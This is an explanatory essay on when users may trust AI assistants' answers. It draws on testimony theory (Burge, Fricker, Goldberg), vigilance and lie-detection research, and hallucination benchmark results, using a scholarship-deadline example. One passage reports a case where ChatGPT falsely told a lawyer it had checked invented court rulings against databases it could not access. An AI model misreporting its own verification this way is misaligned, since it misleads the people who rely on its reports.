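# Trusting and Checking AI Answers: Default Trust, Epistemic Vigilance and Background Verification

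## The question and its terms

People who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini accept most of the answers without examining them. Some of those answers are wrong, and the wrong ones tend to read as well as the right ones. How users should treat such a source is a question in the epistemology of testimony, the branch of philosophy that studies when a person may believe what someone else says. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers study how users actually treat it, using experiments that measure how often people follow a machine's bad advice.

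The problem of when to trust what others tell us is much older than AI. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), citing the philosopher John Hardwig, note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject. Everyone therefore depends on the word of other people. Train passengers, for example, rely on the timetable without checking it. Unlike a timetable, an assistant answers questions on nearly anything, in the same even prose whether or not it has good information.

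Suppose someone applying for a scholarship asks an AI assistant when the deadline is. Within seconds, the assistant answers that it is 15 January at 5 p.m. local time, adds that referees must upload their letters by then, and suggests submitting a day early. The answer is clear, well organised and confident, but it may be wrong. For example, 15 January might be last year's deadline, and this year's might be 8 January. The applicant could find this out in about a minute by checking the scholarship's own page. An applicant who doesn't check may miss the deadline and have to wait a year to apply.

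### Trust and reliance

The applicant who copies the assistant's date into a calendar is relying on the assistant and probably also trusts it. Reliance is acting on a source's output, whatever one's attitude to it. Trust is the attitude of counting on a source without keeping its possible failure in mind. Either can occur without the other. If the scholarship page is down and time is short, an applicant may rely on the assistant's date while worrying about it all week. Another applicant may trust the assistant completely but decide not to apply, and so never act on the date.

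Philosophers disagree about what trust is. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts by loosely describing it as an attitude, or a mixture of attitudes, that involves some real vulnerability to the trusted party. Most accounts add that the trusted party must be an agent with goodwill or some responsiveness to the person who trusts. Trust in an AI assistant is hard to describe in these terms, because it is at best disputed whether a language model has goodwill. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, identifies a kind of trust that doesn't require the trusted party to be an agent. A climber trusts a rope in this way by putting worries about it out of mind, and people trust an online calendar by turning up to whatever it lists. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, treats trust as a primitive stance that comes before justified belief. On this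 view, people take that stance toward objects and their own senses as well as toward each other, and it is a mistake to analyse trust as reliance plus something else.

Nguyen's account of trust is enough for the deadline case. It fits the way people treat a tool that has worked a few hundred times, and it is the account on which checking looks most like a problem. Many people trust things that don't deserve it, so whether the applicant's trust is warranted is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy builds its entry on trust around that question.

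Reliance can go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance is acting on a wrong output when one could have rejected it, as when the applicant accepts the incorrect date of 15 January although the official page is a click away. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a correct output. For example, an applicant who has read a lot about AI errors might dismiss a correct date and rely on a friend's faulty memory of last year instead. Both terms describe what users do, which experimenters can count, rather than how users feel about the assistant. Evidence that people over-rely on AI therefore doesn't by itself show that they trust it.

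### Vigilance without distrust

Default trust is accepting what a source says unless something gives a reason not to. The condition matters because most people would call someone gullible if they accepted what a source said and could never notice a reason for doubt.

Epistemic vigilance, a term from the work of the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues, refers to the mental capacities that guard against being misinformed by others. People can direct these capacities at the source or at the content. For example, an applicant who wonders whether an assistant would have up-to-date information about one small university is being vigilant about the source. If the applicant notices that the stated deadline falls before applications open, that is vigilance about the content, and it doesn't require any view about the assistant.

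Vigilance is different from distrust, which is an expectation that the source will fail or mislead. A distrustful applicant leaves the date out of the calendar until something confirms it, while a vigilant one may write it in at once and still be able to cross it out later. People are vigilant in this way toward friends and good newspapers, which they don't distrust. Distrust is also more than a lack of trust, since someone opening an assistant for the first time may neither trust nor distrust it.

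Users become vigilant when they notice a warning sign, a feature of an answer or its setting that they take as evidence of error. They may be mistaken, as when a clumsy phrase or a missing link makes an applicant suspicious of a correct date. A defeater, by contrast, is a reason that removes the justification for accepting a claim. If the applicant has received an email from the university announcing new deadlines for this year, that email is a defeater for a date taken from last year's page. The applicant might still fail to connect the two, so even a user who responds to every warning sign can miss a defeater.

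### Two things that "background verification" can mean

Suppose the applicant reads the answer while thinking about the essay still to be written, and suddenly wonders whether the 15th is a public holiday there. This is background monitoring, a sensitivity to signs of error that runs without deliberate attention and prompts a check when a sign appears. Opening the scholarship page to compare dates would then be an explicit check, a deliberate act of testing a claim. Recalculating a figure or asking someone else would also count.

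Another applicant has no sense that anything is wrong but opens the page anyway, as they do for any date that matters. This is a habitual check. It is still explicit, since the user opens a page and compares the date, but it is triggered by a type of claim or situation rather than a fresh decision. Drivers similarly glance in the mirror before changing lanes without first suspecting that a car is there.

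"Background verification" could describe the first applicant's unattended alertness or the second's routine act. In its full sense, it means background monitoring and habitual checks working together. The two are worth distinguishing because they fail in different cases. Monitoring depends on a sign that something is wrong, so if last year's date looks as plausible as this year's, even an alert reader has nothing to notice. A habit of checking dates would catch the error without any sign, but a habit covers only the kinds of claim that trigger it. An applicant who always checks dates may still miss a wrong word limit for the essay.

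### Why a false sentence comes out as fluent as a true one

How much monitoring can achieve depends on whether errors leave signs, and there is some reason to worry that a language model's errors may not. The model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text, usually a word or part of one, from the question and what it has written so far. It learned to do this from enormous quantities of text, from which it also acquired an uneven store of facts. That text includes a great many sentences announcing deadlines, but perhaps only a handful, or none, that give the date for this scholarship in this year. The model can therefore produce a flawless announcement in which the date is little more than plausible filler. A person who half remembers a date often hesitates audibly, but a model can state one with the same grammar and assurance whether or not it learned the date reliably.

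Marchal and colleagues, writing about persuasion, point out that models can sound coherent and authoritative even when they are hallucinating, the field's usual word for stating falsehoods as fact. Searching the web helps because the assistant no longer has to depend on what it learned in training, but if it retrieves last year's page, it will report last year's date just as smoothly.

Readers sometimes cannot tell from an answer alone whether it is correct. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, give an example from a benchmark, or standard test, of factual knowledge. The question is about the heating value of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8, but a reader without the reference table could not tell from the number that an answer of 28.0 is wrong.

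Drawing on work by Kalai and colleagues, Jackson and colleagues argue in the same paper that models answer when they could admit ignorance partly because most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining. A guess might earn credit, while "I don't know" never does, and training that follows these incentives reinforces overconfidence.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures this tendency directly. Only an expert in the field would be likely to know the answer to each question. Models get no search tools and are instructed to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A grading model sorts each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

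Leading models differ widely in what Artificial Analysis calls their "hallucination rate". Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported a rate of 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4 percent for Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59 percent for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

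It would be a serious misreading to conclude that 59 percent of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are wrong. The rate is a share of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11 percent of the remaining questions, or about 5 percent of the total, and declined or only partly answered nearly all the others.

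A model that answers more questions correctly can also answer more of them wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, answered 79 percent of questions correctly and had a net score of 67. Since the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12 percent of questions wrongly, more than twice Carbon's figure. A user sees only the answers a model gives, and roughly 13 percent of Fable 5.2's answers on this test were wrong, against about 7 percent of Carbon's, leaving aside partly correct ones. Fable 5.2 also answered about 20 more questions in every hundred correctly than Carbon did, so which model serves a user better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

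These percentages are not error rates for everyday use, since scholarship deadlines are easier to find than the heating value of coal coke, and assistants can often look them up. Models have also improved a great deal. In the 2025 paper, GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81 percent, and only three of the 36 models tested gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the old and new scores aren't exactly comparable, but the change lowered most models' scores and so can't explain the rise. The test isolates how models behave at the edge of their knowledge. The leading systems differ greatly in this respect, so a user who knows only that an assistant is among the best knows little about whether it will admit that it doesn't have a deadline.

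### Three claims that seem to conflict

The applicant's situation can now be put as three claims, each of which looks reasonable taken alone.

1. Trusting a source means setting doubt about it aside.
2. Responsible use of a source that sometimes fails requires checking.
3. People can do both at once, with the same source.

The first is close to Nguyen's account of trust. The figures on guessing support the second, at least for claims that matter, because a confident tone doesn't show whether a model has made up its answer. Ordinary experience supports the third. For example, climbers run a rope through their hands before a climb and then don't think about it while climbing.

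The conflict depends on a further premise, seldom stated, that checking something means keeping in mind that it may be wrong. On that premise, the applicant who opens the scholarship page has stopped trusting the assistant, and the applicant who goes on trusting it is careless. This is roughly how an argument that checking destroys trust works. Anyone who wants to keep the third claim has to weaken one of the first two or reject the added premise. Habitual checking gives a reason to doubt that premise, since an applicant who opens the page for every important date need not suspect this one. Whether such a person still trusts the assistant is a philosophical question, but finding out how many users have the habit, and whether it lasts once the assistant has been right fifty times in a row, requires observation.

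## The case for trusting by default

An applicant who copies a scholarship deadline from an AI assistant without opening the scholarship page hasn't obviously done anything wrong, because people take each other's word in the same way. In *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, Graham (2016) imagines a stranger who mentions that she grew up in Spokane, a city the listener has never heard of. The listener has no evidence about whether she is honest or well informed. Most listeners would believe her, and many philosophers think they would be right to. If the same is true of AI answers, using an assistant responsibly requires much less checking than it first appears to.

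### Whether taking someone's word needs evidence

John Locke thought that taking someone's word could never give us knowledge. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) quotes a 1690 passage in which he wrote that other people's opinions make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Plato had a similarly low opinion of testimony, also because the hearer doesn't check the report and so depends on the reliability and sincerity of people who are often strangers.

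David Hume held that testimony can justify belief, but only because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this position reductionism, because it reduces the authority of someone's word to other kinds of evidence, such as perception and memory. DuVall (2026) explains it with two cases in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*. In one, a friend who is usually right about such things says that the main road is closed. In the other, a new neighbour, who is a stranger, says the same. A reductionist would believe the friend, whose record is evidence, but not the neighbour.

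Elizabeth Fricker, a contemporary reductionist, thinks a hearer should always assess a speaker by asking what best explains the remark. A friend who reports seeing a flying saucer may be joking, deluded or right. It is reasonable to believe her only if the best explanation is that she is sincere and knows what she is talking about. Fricker considers it gullible to believe the friend without making this assessment.

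Anti-reductionists would believe the neighbour too. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave this view its classic form in 1764. He thought God had given people two dispositions that fit together: a principle of veracity, which leads them to speak the truth, and a principle of credulity, which leads them to believe what others tell them.

Modern anti-reductionists such as C. A. J. Coady appeal to language instead of God. As Sperber and colleagues present the argument, words could not have acquired stable shared meanings unless most statements were true. If people said "rain" as often in sunshine as in wet weather, no child could learn what the word means. This is a good reason to think that what a community says is mostly true, but it gives little support for believing a particular speaker about a particular subject. The argument is weaker still for a language model, because human speakers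 have already fixed the meanings of the words it uses. People would still know what "deadline" means even if a model got every scholarship deadline wrong.

### Burge's acceptance principle

The American philosopher Tyler Burge gave default trust a precise form in 1993 with his acceptance principle, which says that a person is entitled to believe what a source presents as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason against it. An entitlement, in Burge's sense, is a right to believe something, and a person can have that right without being able to explain it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* gives the example of children, who are entitled to believe what they see although they lack the concepts to say why.

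Graham reconstructs Burge's argument roughly as follows.

1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, since a rational being forms mostly true beliefs and presents them to others.
3. An intelligible statement is therefore a sign of truth.

Each step allows exceptions, so a hearer can lose the entitlement. Burge differs from Hume in that neither of his premises relies on past experience of honest speakers. He at first concluded that people could sometimes know things from testimony by reason alone. Although he kept the acceptance principle, he later came to see this conclusion as a large mistake, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because a hearer must at least perceive the words.

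One objection is that rational people lie when it suits them. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar may be acting sensibly but goes against that function, and a hearer who sees no sign of special interests may presume that the speaker is presenting the truth.

Graham doubts that something with a function must perform it reliably. The mechanism that makes a rabbit bolt has the function of detecting danger, and it works often enough to keep rabbits alive, even though most of its alarms may be false. Reason could likewise have the function of presenting truth without doing so reliably. Graham grants the acceptance principle and disputes only that it rests on reason alone. If it rests instead on contingent facts about human social life, extending it to machines requires finding out whether similar facts hold for them.

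### The argument from lack of time

A more practical defence of default trust is that no one can check most of the information they have to use. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a person can have good reason to believe something because an expert has good reasons for it, even if the person has never seen those reasons and couldn't judge them. Neil Levy is among the philosophers who defend default trust today.

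Checking an answer still leaves a person dependent on what others say. An applicant who opens the scholarship page takes the word of whoever edits it, and the editor probably took the word of a committee. Checking usually replaces a less reliable source with a more reliable one, but the applicant eventually has to trust someone without checking further.

Sperber and colleagues add that other people are generally mistaken no more often than we are, and know things that we don't. Even blind reliance on their competence should therefore benefit us. The greater danger is that they may deceive us because their interests differ from ours. With an AI assistant, the relative risks of error and deception are roughly reversed. The applicant has good reason to wonder whether the assistant has the right date, but little reason to suspect it of trying to sabotage the application.

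People don't have time to check most claims, but they can still choose which ones to check. A date that a year's funding depends on is obviously worth the minute it takes to check. Hardwig's argument also assumes that somebody has good reasons for the claim, but nobody does when a model fills in a plausible date.

### Whether people accept claims automatically

Some defenders of default trust also claim that people begin by accepting what they hear and doubt it only afterwards. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested this in the early 1990s. In a typical experiment, they told participants they would learn words of Hopi, a Native American language, and showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star". The signal TRUE or FALSE appeared shortly after each sentence, and the experimenters sometimes distracted participants while they were taking it in. Later, participants saw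 the sentences again and judged whether each was true.

The distraction tested two accounts of belief against each other. In the first, people understand a sentence and only then decide whether to accept it, so those who missed the signal should have no particular tendency to call the sentence true. In the second, understanding a sentence already involves accepting it, so people who missed the signal FALSE should go on believing it. As Gilbert and colleagues predicted, distraction led people to remember false sentences as true.

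The result may depend heavily on the choice of sentences. Participants had little reason to remember that a Monishna isn't a star, because nothing follows from it. But learning that "Patrick is a good father" is false suggests a good deal about Patrick. Sperber and colleagues report that Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov ran otherwise similar experiments in 2005, using statements whose falsehood was informative in this way, and did not find automatic acceptance.

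Whether people accept a claim therefore seems to depend partly on whether they have any use for knowing that it is false. This is mildly reassuring about the applicant, who cares a great deal about the deadline. In both sets of experiments, however, a signal marked the false statements, and the researchers tested whether participants retained the correction. Neither team tested whether people notice a false statement unaided, as users of AI must, because an assistant doesn't mark its mistakes.

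Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, deals more directly with that situation. It holds that people don't ordinarily consider whether a message is true unless something triggers the question. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies the theory to AI and opens with students who used hallucinated references, which are citations to works that don't exist. Such a reference has an author, title, journal and year in the right places, so a student may find nothing to trigger doubt, even though a library catalogue search would usually expose it at once. Levine calls fact-checking the gold standard for establishing truth, but it can't help people who never wonder whether something is true. Hasson's results fit the theory if having something at stake can trigger the question.

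Levine's theory also holds that most information is accurate enough, which would make trusting by default sensible. The AA-Omniscience results suggest that the accuracy of AI answers depends on the model and the question.

### Whether a model means to tell the truth

Burge's argument applies to any rational source, which Graham says could be a human, a Martian or an intelligent blob, so it doesn't exclude AI in advance. Whether AI qualifies depends on the basis for the entitlement to trust, which could be a speaker's intention to tell the truth, the source's general reliability, or the penalties speakers face for saying false things.

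Freiman (2024) writes in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that accounts of testimony commonly require a speaker with intentions. Jennifer Lackey also reserves testimony for persons, even though her definition counts a communication as testimony if a hearer can reasonably take it to convey information.

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus gives the example of a student who mentions being from Vermont. Believing the student presupposes that the student knows this and is being sincere. Sincerity means saying what one believes, so the idea doesn't apply to a chatbot that has no beliefs. Magnus also argues that chatbots have a model of discourse but not of the world, and cites a 2023 case in which ChatGPT assured a lawyer that it had checked invented court rulings against legal databases it had no way of consulting. Current assistants can often look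 things up, so the example is dated, but the point about sincerity doesn't depend on it.

A model may inherit its truthfulness from the people who wrote its training text. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) allows for some of this inheritance, but predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than details such as who said something, where it came from and what evidence counted against it. A correct answer about a scholarship deadline depends on those details, including whether a later notice replaced the date.

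Developers can also train a model toward something like Reid's principle of veracity. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that fine-tuning a model for correctness may give its outputs the function of describing the world, which the outputs of a model without fine-tuning lack. That function would partly substitute for a truthful intention. As with the rabbit, though, the outputs could have this function without fulfilling it reliably.

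### Whether general reliability is enough

Reliability doesn't require a mind, so it seems the easiest of these conditions for a machine to meet. Magnus objects that chatbots have no single rate of truth, because their accuracy varies with the product, version, topic and wording of the question. People's accuracy also varies to some extent, and hearers cope by trusting selectively. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that users already adjust their trust in AI according to the subject, the difficulty of the task and the system's record. But these users are relying on evidence about the source, which is what reductionists require. Such evidence may well justify accepting an answer without examining it, but that justification is different from Burge's entitlement, which doesn't depend on evidence about the source.

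Burge measures reliability in normal conditions, roughly those in which a capacity developed. People developed their capacity to understand language among other people, so reading a model's fluent text arguably falls outside those conditions. On Burge's view, a hearer who is unwittingly outside them keeps the entitlement. But most ChatGPT users know they are reading a machine's output, and many know that it sometimes makes things up. That knowledge looks like a reason to withhold belief in an answer about an obscure fact until something else supports it, though it hardly matters when the answer is the capital of France.

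Burge did extend the entitlement to one kind of machine. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Their proof required a computer to run continuously for more than a month to work through 1,834 cases. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree with Burge that the two mathematicians could rely on the result much as they would on their own memory of a proof. The program carried out their reasoning in steps they understood.

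Duede and Davey deny that this holds for language models, because nobody can say what procedure leads from the question to the answer. They compare such a system to a mathematical genius whose explanations no one can follow. A good record gives others inductive grounds to believe the genius, but not the kind of warrant a proof gives. They propose attaching a transparent proof-checker to the model. For a scholarship deadline, which no proof-checker can confirm, the nearest equivalent is the scholarship's own page.

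### Whether anyone answers for a false statement

People who make false statements can face consequences, such as losing credibility or a job. This gives a hearer some reason to trust even a stranger. Butlin and Viebahn think that something can make assertions only if it is open to sanction by those it deals with, and that even fine-tuned models don't meet this condition.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a more drastic conclusion, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom. On Brandom's view, to assert something is to take on a responsibility to defend it and act accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no idea that this is a reason to leave, hasn't really made the claim. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't make claims because they can't bear responsibility. They liken AI outputs to the squawks of a parrot trained to say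 "That is red" in front of red things. People can learn from a reliable parrot as they learn from a measuring instrument, but its squawks are worthless as evidence unless somebody vouches for it.

The company behind an assistant may offer little assurance about any single answer. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating chatbots as proxies doesn't close the gap in responsibility. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, examine whether the law makes providers responsible for the truth of their models' answers and whether such a duty would be feasible. Even with that duty in place, a company would be more likely to suffer for a pattern of errors than for one wrong deadline, so the applicant could infer little from the threat about this particular answer.

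### Testifier or instrument

Other philosophers try to place AI between human speakers and measuring instruments. Williams and Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots*, call chatbots "proto-assertors". Freiman proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, for output that states something, comes from a system with no other human directly involved, and seems to the user like human speech. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, sees little use in new categories and would rather model AI systems as if they were human testifiers. *The Inconsistency Critique*, which is mainly about AI systems' reports of their own inner states, argues more combatively that people who form beliefs from AI outputs and act on them already treat those outputs as evidence, so they should evaluate them by the procedures they use for testimony in general.

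Whether an assistant is called a testifier may not matter much. Fricker classes automated railway announcements as "fake testimony", yet thinks a passenger who finds out that the voice is automatic still has good grounds for believing it. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless and that users engage in a kind of make-believe when they read them as statements, but that people can still gain knowledge from them. An assistant's answers could be well worth believing even if it is only an instrument, and calling it a testifier wouldn't make them more accurate.

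The applicant's best reason to accept an answer without examining it is therefore evidence of how well similar systems do on similar questions. DuVall reaches a compatible conclusion, that a model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but that none of the main theories of testimony justifies trusting one immediately and automatically. This narrower default trust still requires that nothing count against the answer, and Sperber and colleagues question how anyone could recognise when something does without already being vigilant.

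## What active-checking accounts of vigilance require

Anyone who accepts an answer unless something counts against it has to be able to notice when something does. Sperber and colleagues conclude that people can't wait until trust runs into trouble to become vigilant. They think people assess what they hear or read all the time, usually without being aware of it. Some philosophers go further and hold that monitoring is a duty, so a hearer who isn't monitoring a speaker has no right to believe what she says. Most of these views would require the scholarship applicant to do surprisingly little.

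### The argument for constant vigilance

Sperber and colleagues present a programme for research more than a proof, but their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People gain a great deal from what others tell them.
2. Speakers want to influence their hearers, and a false statement sometimes does this better than a true one.
3. If hearers had no defence against false statements, listening could cost them more than they gained from it, and communication would break down.
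4. Communication hasn't broken down, so people must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average.
5. They can't do this by trusting until something is amiss, because they would already have to be alert in order to notice it.
6. Vigilance therefore runs alongside comprehension.

The evolutionary part of this argument, up to step 4, depends on the risk of deception. Sperber and colleagues are less sure that people need to be vigilant about competence. They think this depends on how much effort such vigilance takes and how well it works. An AI user mostly faces error rather than deception, so evolution gives less reason to expect people to have good defences against AI mistakes. Step 5 doesn't depend on evolution and applies to any source that is sometimes wrong.

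Sperber and colleagues suggest that every statement may set off two processes at once. One works out what the statement would mean for the hearer if it were true, while the other assesses whether to believe it. They object that default trust instead treats the mind like an old-fashioned flow chart, in which each mechanism does nothing until its turn comes. Understanding a statement requires a tentative kind of trust, since the hearer interprets it as if about to accept it, but the hearer can still withhold belief.

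Sperber and colleagues compare epistemic vigilance to the way people watch each other on a crowded street. Any passer-by might bump into us, by accident or on purpose, yet we can walk among them without hesitation because we monitor where others are going and look out for anyone who is distracted or aggressive. This monitoring is usually too slight to make walking less pleasant, and it increases when the situation requires it. Sperber and colleagues think pedestrians can trust each other largely because they all monitor one another.

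The pedestrian analogy shows that a person can be relaxed and alert at once. It fits AI answers less well, because a pedestrian on a collision course is visible and will usually step aside too. An applicant who reads a wrong deadline in an AI answer may see nothing unusual, and nobody else is watching for the mistake.

### Source, content and effort

Vigilance toward a source means judging its competence and benevolence, or whether it has the information and intends to share it. Both vary with the situation. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, people can trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judging each case separately takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression instead. In a 2006 study by Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov, participants judged how trustworthy strangers looked in photographs. Judgements made after a tenth of a second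 correlated at 0.73 with judgements made without a time limit. People evidently judge trustworthiness very quickly, though the study doesn't show that they judge it well. An applicant who has found an assistant excellent at editing essays may form a similar general impression and trust it about deadlines too.

Vigilance toward content works by comparing a statement with what the hearer already believes. Nobody can check a statement against all their beliefs, but understanding it brings some related ones to mind, and Sperber and colleagues think people use these for an imperfect check that takes little effort. Suppose a hearer believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy says he is 22. Qualifying as a doctor takes many years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil isn't a doctor. If neither option is clearly more plausible, the hearer usually has to stop and decide between them.

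An applicant who notices that a scholarship's deadline falls before applications open is making the same kind of comparison, which requires a belief about when applications open.

People also put more effort into vigilance when a statement matters to them, which is how Sperber and colleagues explain Gilbert's results. Someone who overhears a radio comment about a sport they don't follow has no reason to work out whether it is true, whereas the applicant should read the date carefully. But careful reading can only reveal conflicts with what the applicant already knows, so a wrong date may look as plausible as before.

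### Fricker's duty to monitor

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, argues that hearers ought to be vigilant. She argues against the view that a hearer may presume any speaker trustworthy without evidence, which she calls "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". One argument for that view is that people often gain knowledge from what others say but usually can't confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy, so they must have a right to trust without confirmation.

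Fricker rejects the second premise. She argues that a hearer needs to establish only that a particular speaker is sincere and competent about the subject at hand, which is often possible because it requires only a modest understanding of why the speaker is making the claim. She grants that nobody could show that testimony in general is reliable without relying on testimony, since children learn their language and most of their beliefs about the world by simply trusting people.

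She also has a positive reason for requiring some assessment. Every competent speaker knows that false statements are quite common, at least on some subjects. If a significant share of statements are false, the fact that someone said something isn't enough to justify believing it.

The assessment can be very light. Fricker says that a hearer should evaluate a speaker continually, but that she typically does this unconsciously and needs nothing like the vetting done by MI5, the British security service. She must be someone who would notice any signs of untrustworthiness and respond appropriately, even if she could report only that she didn't like the look of someone. Fricker allows a hearer who is monitoring in the background like this to assume that the speaker is sincere until such a sign appears.

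Fricker admits that honest mistakes are harder to detect than insincerity. She thinks liars often give themselves away by their manner, but someone who sincerely believes a falsehood may not. The hearer usually needs to know something about the speaker's talents and failings to judge their competence. An AI assistant's mistakes resemble honest ones in this respect, so knowing that assistants sometimes retrieve last year's page would help the applicant more than looking for odd wording.

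### Monitoring without reductionism

Goldberg and Henderson (2006), in *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, argue that anti-reductionists can require monitoring too, so rejecting Fricker's reductionism need not lead to gullibility. Grodniewicz, in *Effective filtering*, quotes a precise version of the requirement that Sanford Goldberg gave a year later. It says that a hearer is justified in accepting a statement if there are no undefeated good reasons against it and the hearer would have been sensitive to such reasons if there were any. Goldberg requires hearers to stay alert to defeaters, but not to search for them.

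Goldberg illustrates the need for this sensitivity with a character called Polyanna, whom Herbert (2025) also discusses in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*. Polyanna believes whatever anyone tells her and would keep believing it even if she had excellent reasons not to. Suppose a speaker tells her something true and nothing counts against it. On Herbert's reading of Burge, she is entitled to believe it because she has no stronger reason not to. Goldberg thinks she isn't justified, since she would have believed it just as readily if it had been obviously false.

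Fricker doubts that a right to trust can survive such a condition. She argues that if hearers must always be alert for signs of untrustworthiness, they are already assessing the speaker, and the supposed right no longer excuses them from anything. The applicant would do much the same under either theory, but a reductionist counts the absence of warning signs as part of the evidence that the source is trustworthy. Goldberg and Henderson hold that the applicant can accept the date on the assistant's word, but must be sensitive to warning signs to do so responsibly.

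The absence of warning signs makes an answer more likely to be right only if wrong answers sometimes show such signs. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers are wrong, and a user's monitoring flags half of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. Of the 95 unflagged answers, 5 are wrong, so the risk of error falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent. If wrong answers never show any sign, the risk remains 10 percent however attentively the user reads.

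### How well people detect falsehoods

In *The Evolution of Testimony*, the philosopher Kourken Michaelian distinguishes bare vigilance, which means looking out for deception, from effective vigilance, which means detecting it often. He accepts that people look out for deception to some extent, but argues that they seldom detect it.

In a typical lie-detection experiment, participants watch short videos of strangers, half of whom are lying, and say who is telling the truth. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 percent, and the psychologist Aldert Vrij found an average of about 54 percent across many studies. One reason accuracy is so low is that people look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64 percent of respondents said that liars look away. Of the 46 studies of gaze that Vrij reviewed, five found that liars looked away more than truth-tellers, six found the opposite,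 and 35 found no relationship.

Even the small advantage over guessing may not come from constant monitoring. Levine's truth-default theory also denies that people routinely question what they hear. He compares lie detection to a test of 100 true-or-false questions. If ten questions are so easy that everybody gets them right, and people guess the other 90, the average score will be about 55. Similarly, a few liars may be so obvious that almost everyone catches them, while most of the rest are undetectable.

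Michaelian therefore thinks that people trust by default and start monitoring deliberately when a speaker behaves oddly. This view also lets him answer the claim that people must already be vigilant to notice trouble. The ordinary attention needed to understand someone is enough to notice that they have suddenly become extremely nervous, just as a person reading on a train will notice a shout without listening for one. In an earlier paper, *In defence of gullibility* (2010), Michaelian concludes that monitoring speakers for trustworthiness is about as reliable as trusting them blindly.

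Fricker replied in 2016 that these experiments don't resemble the settings in which people learn to judge one another. As Grodniewicz reports, she argues that a skill may be reliable in one environment and not in another. She imagines a teenager, Ella, whose friends lie rarely and badly, so she easily catches them. Ella then moves to a school full of practised liars, where the same skill fails. Grodniewicz answers that researchers have also tested friends, couples and families, and found accuracy no higher than 65 percent, and often lower than between strangers. Ella's situation is still a useful comparison for that of someone who is good at spotting a bluffing colleague and now gets answers from an AI assistant.

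Most of this research concerns lies and how people look and sound when telling them. Herbert points out that this work doesn't obviously test whether people notice that a statement conflicts with what they know. Michaelian also mostly sets aside vigilance about competence. The 54 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well users detect AI errors.

The research on reading that Grodniewicz cites is more relevant. It indicates that readers quickly reject statements that conflict with obvious facts, such as "Soft soap is edible", or with something earlier in the text, as when a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger. But they catch almost no plausible falsehoods this way. Grodniewicz thinks that readers assess the source more slowly, so this assessment can lead them to revise a belief but not prevent them from forming it. On this account, an applicant who reads that the deadline is 15 January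 believes it before considering whether the assistant would know.

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, is much more optimistic. Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and evaluate others' arguments. In a 2020 book, Mercier argues more broadly that humans aren't gullible. Propaganda and advertising, for example, mostly fail to change people's minds when they conflict with what people already believe. Research on children also supports this view. Sperber and colleagues report that 16-month-olds notice when someone misuses a familiar word, and that three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before.

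Critics dispute what this evidence shows. Michaelian notes that in the main experiments, children either learned beforehand which informants were untrustworthy or could see for themselves who was wrong. The children may be good at using a known record without being good at detecting a new falsehood. Shieber, in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, accepts that people are vigilant but denies that vigilance reliably tracks truth. He thinks it responds to qualities that have little to do with truth, whereas the theory's supporters assume that tracking truth is the only purpose it could have.

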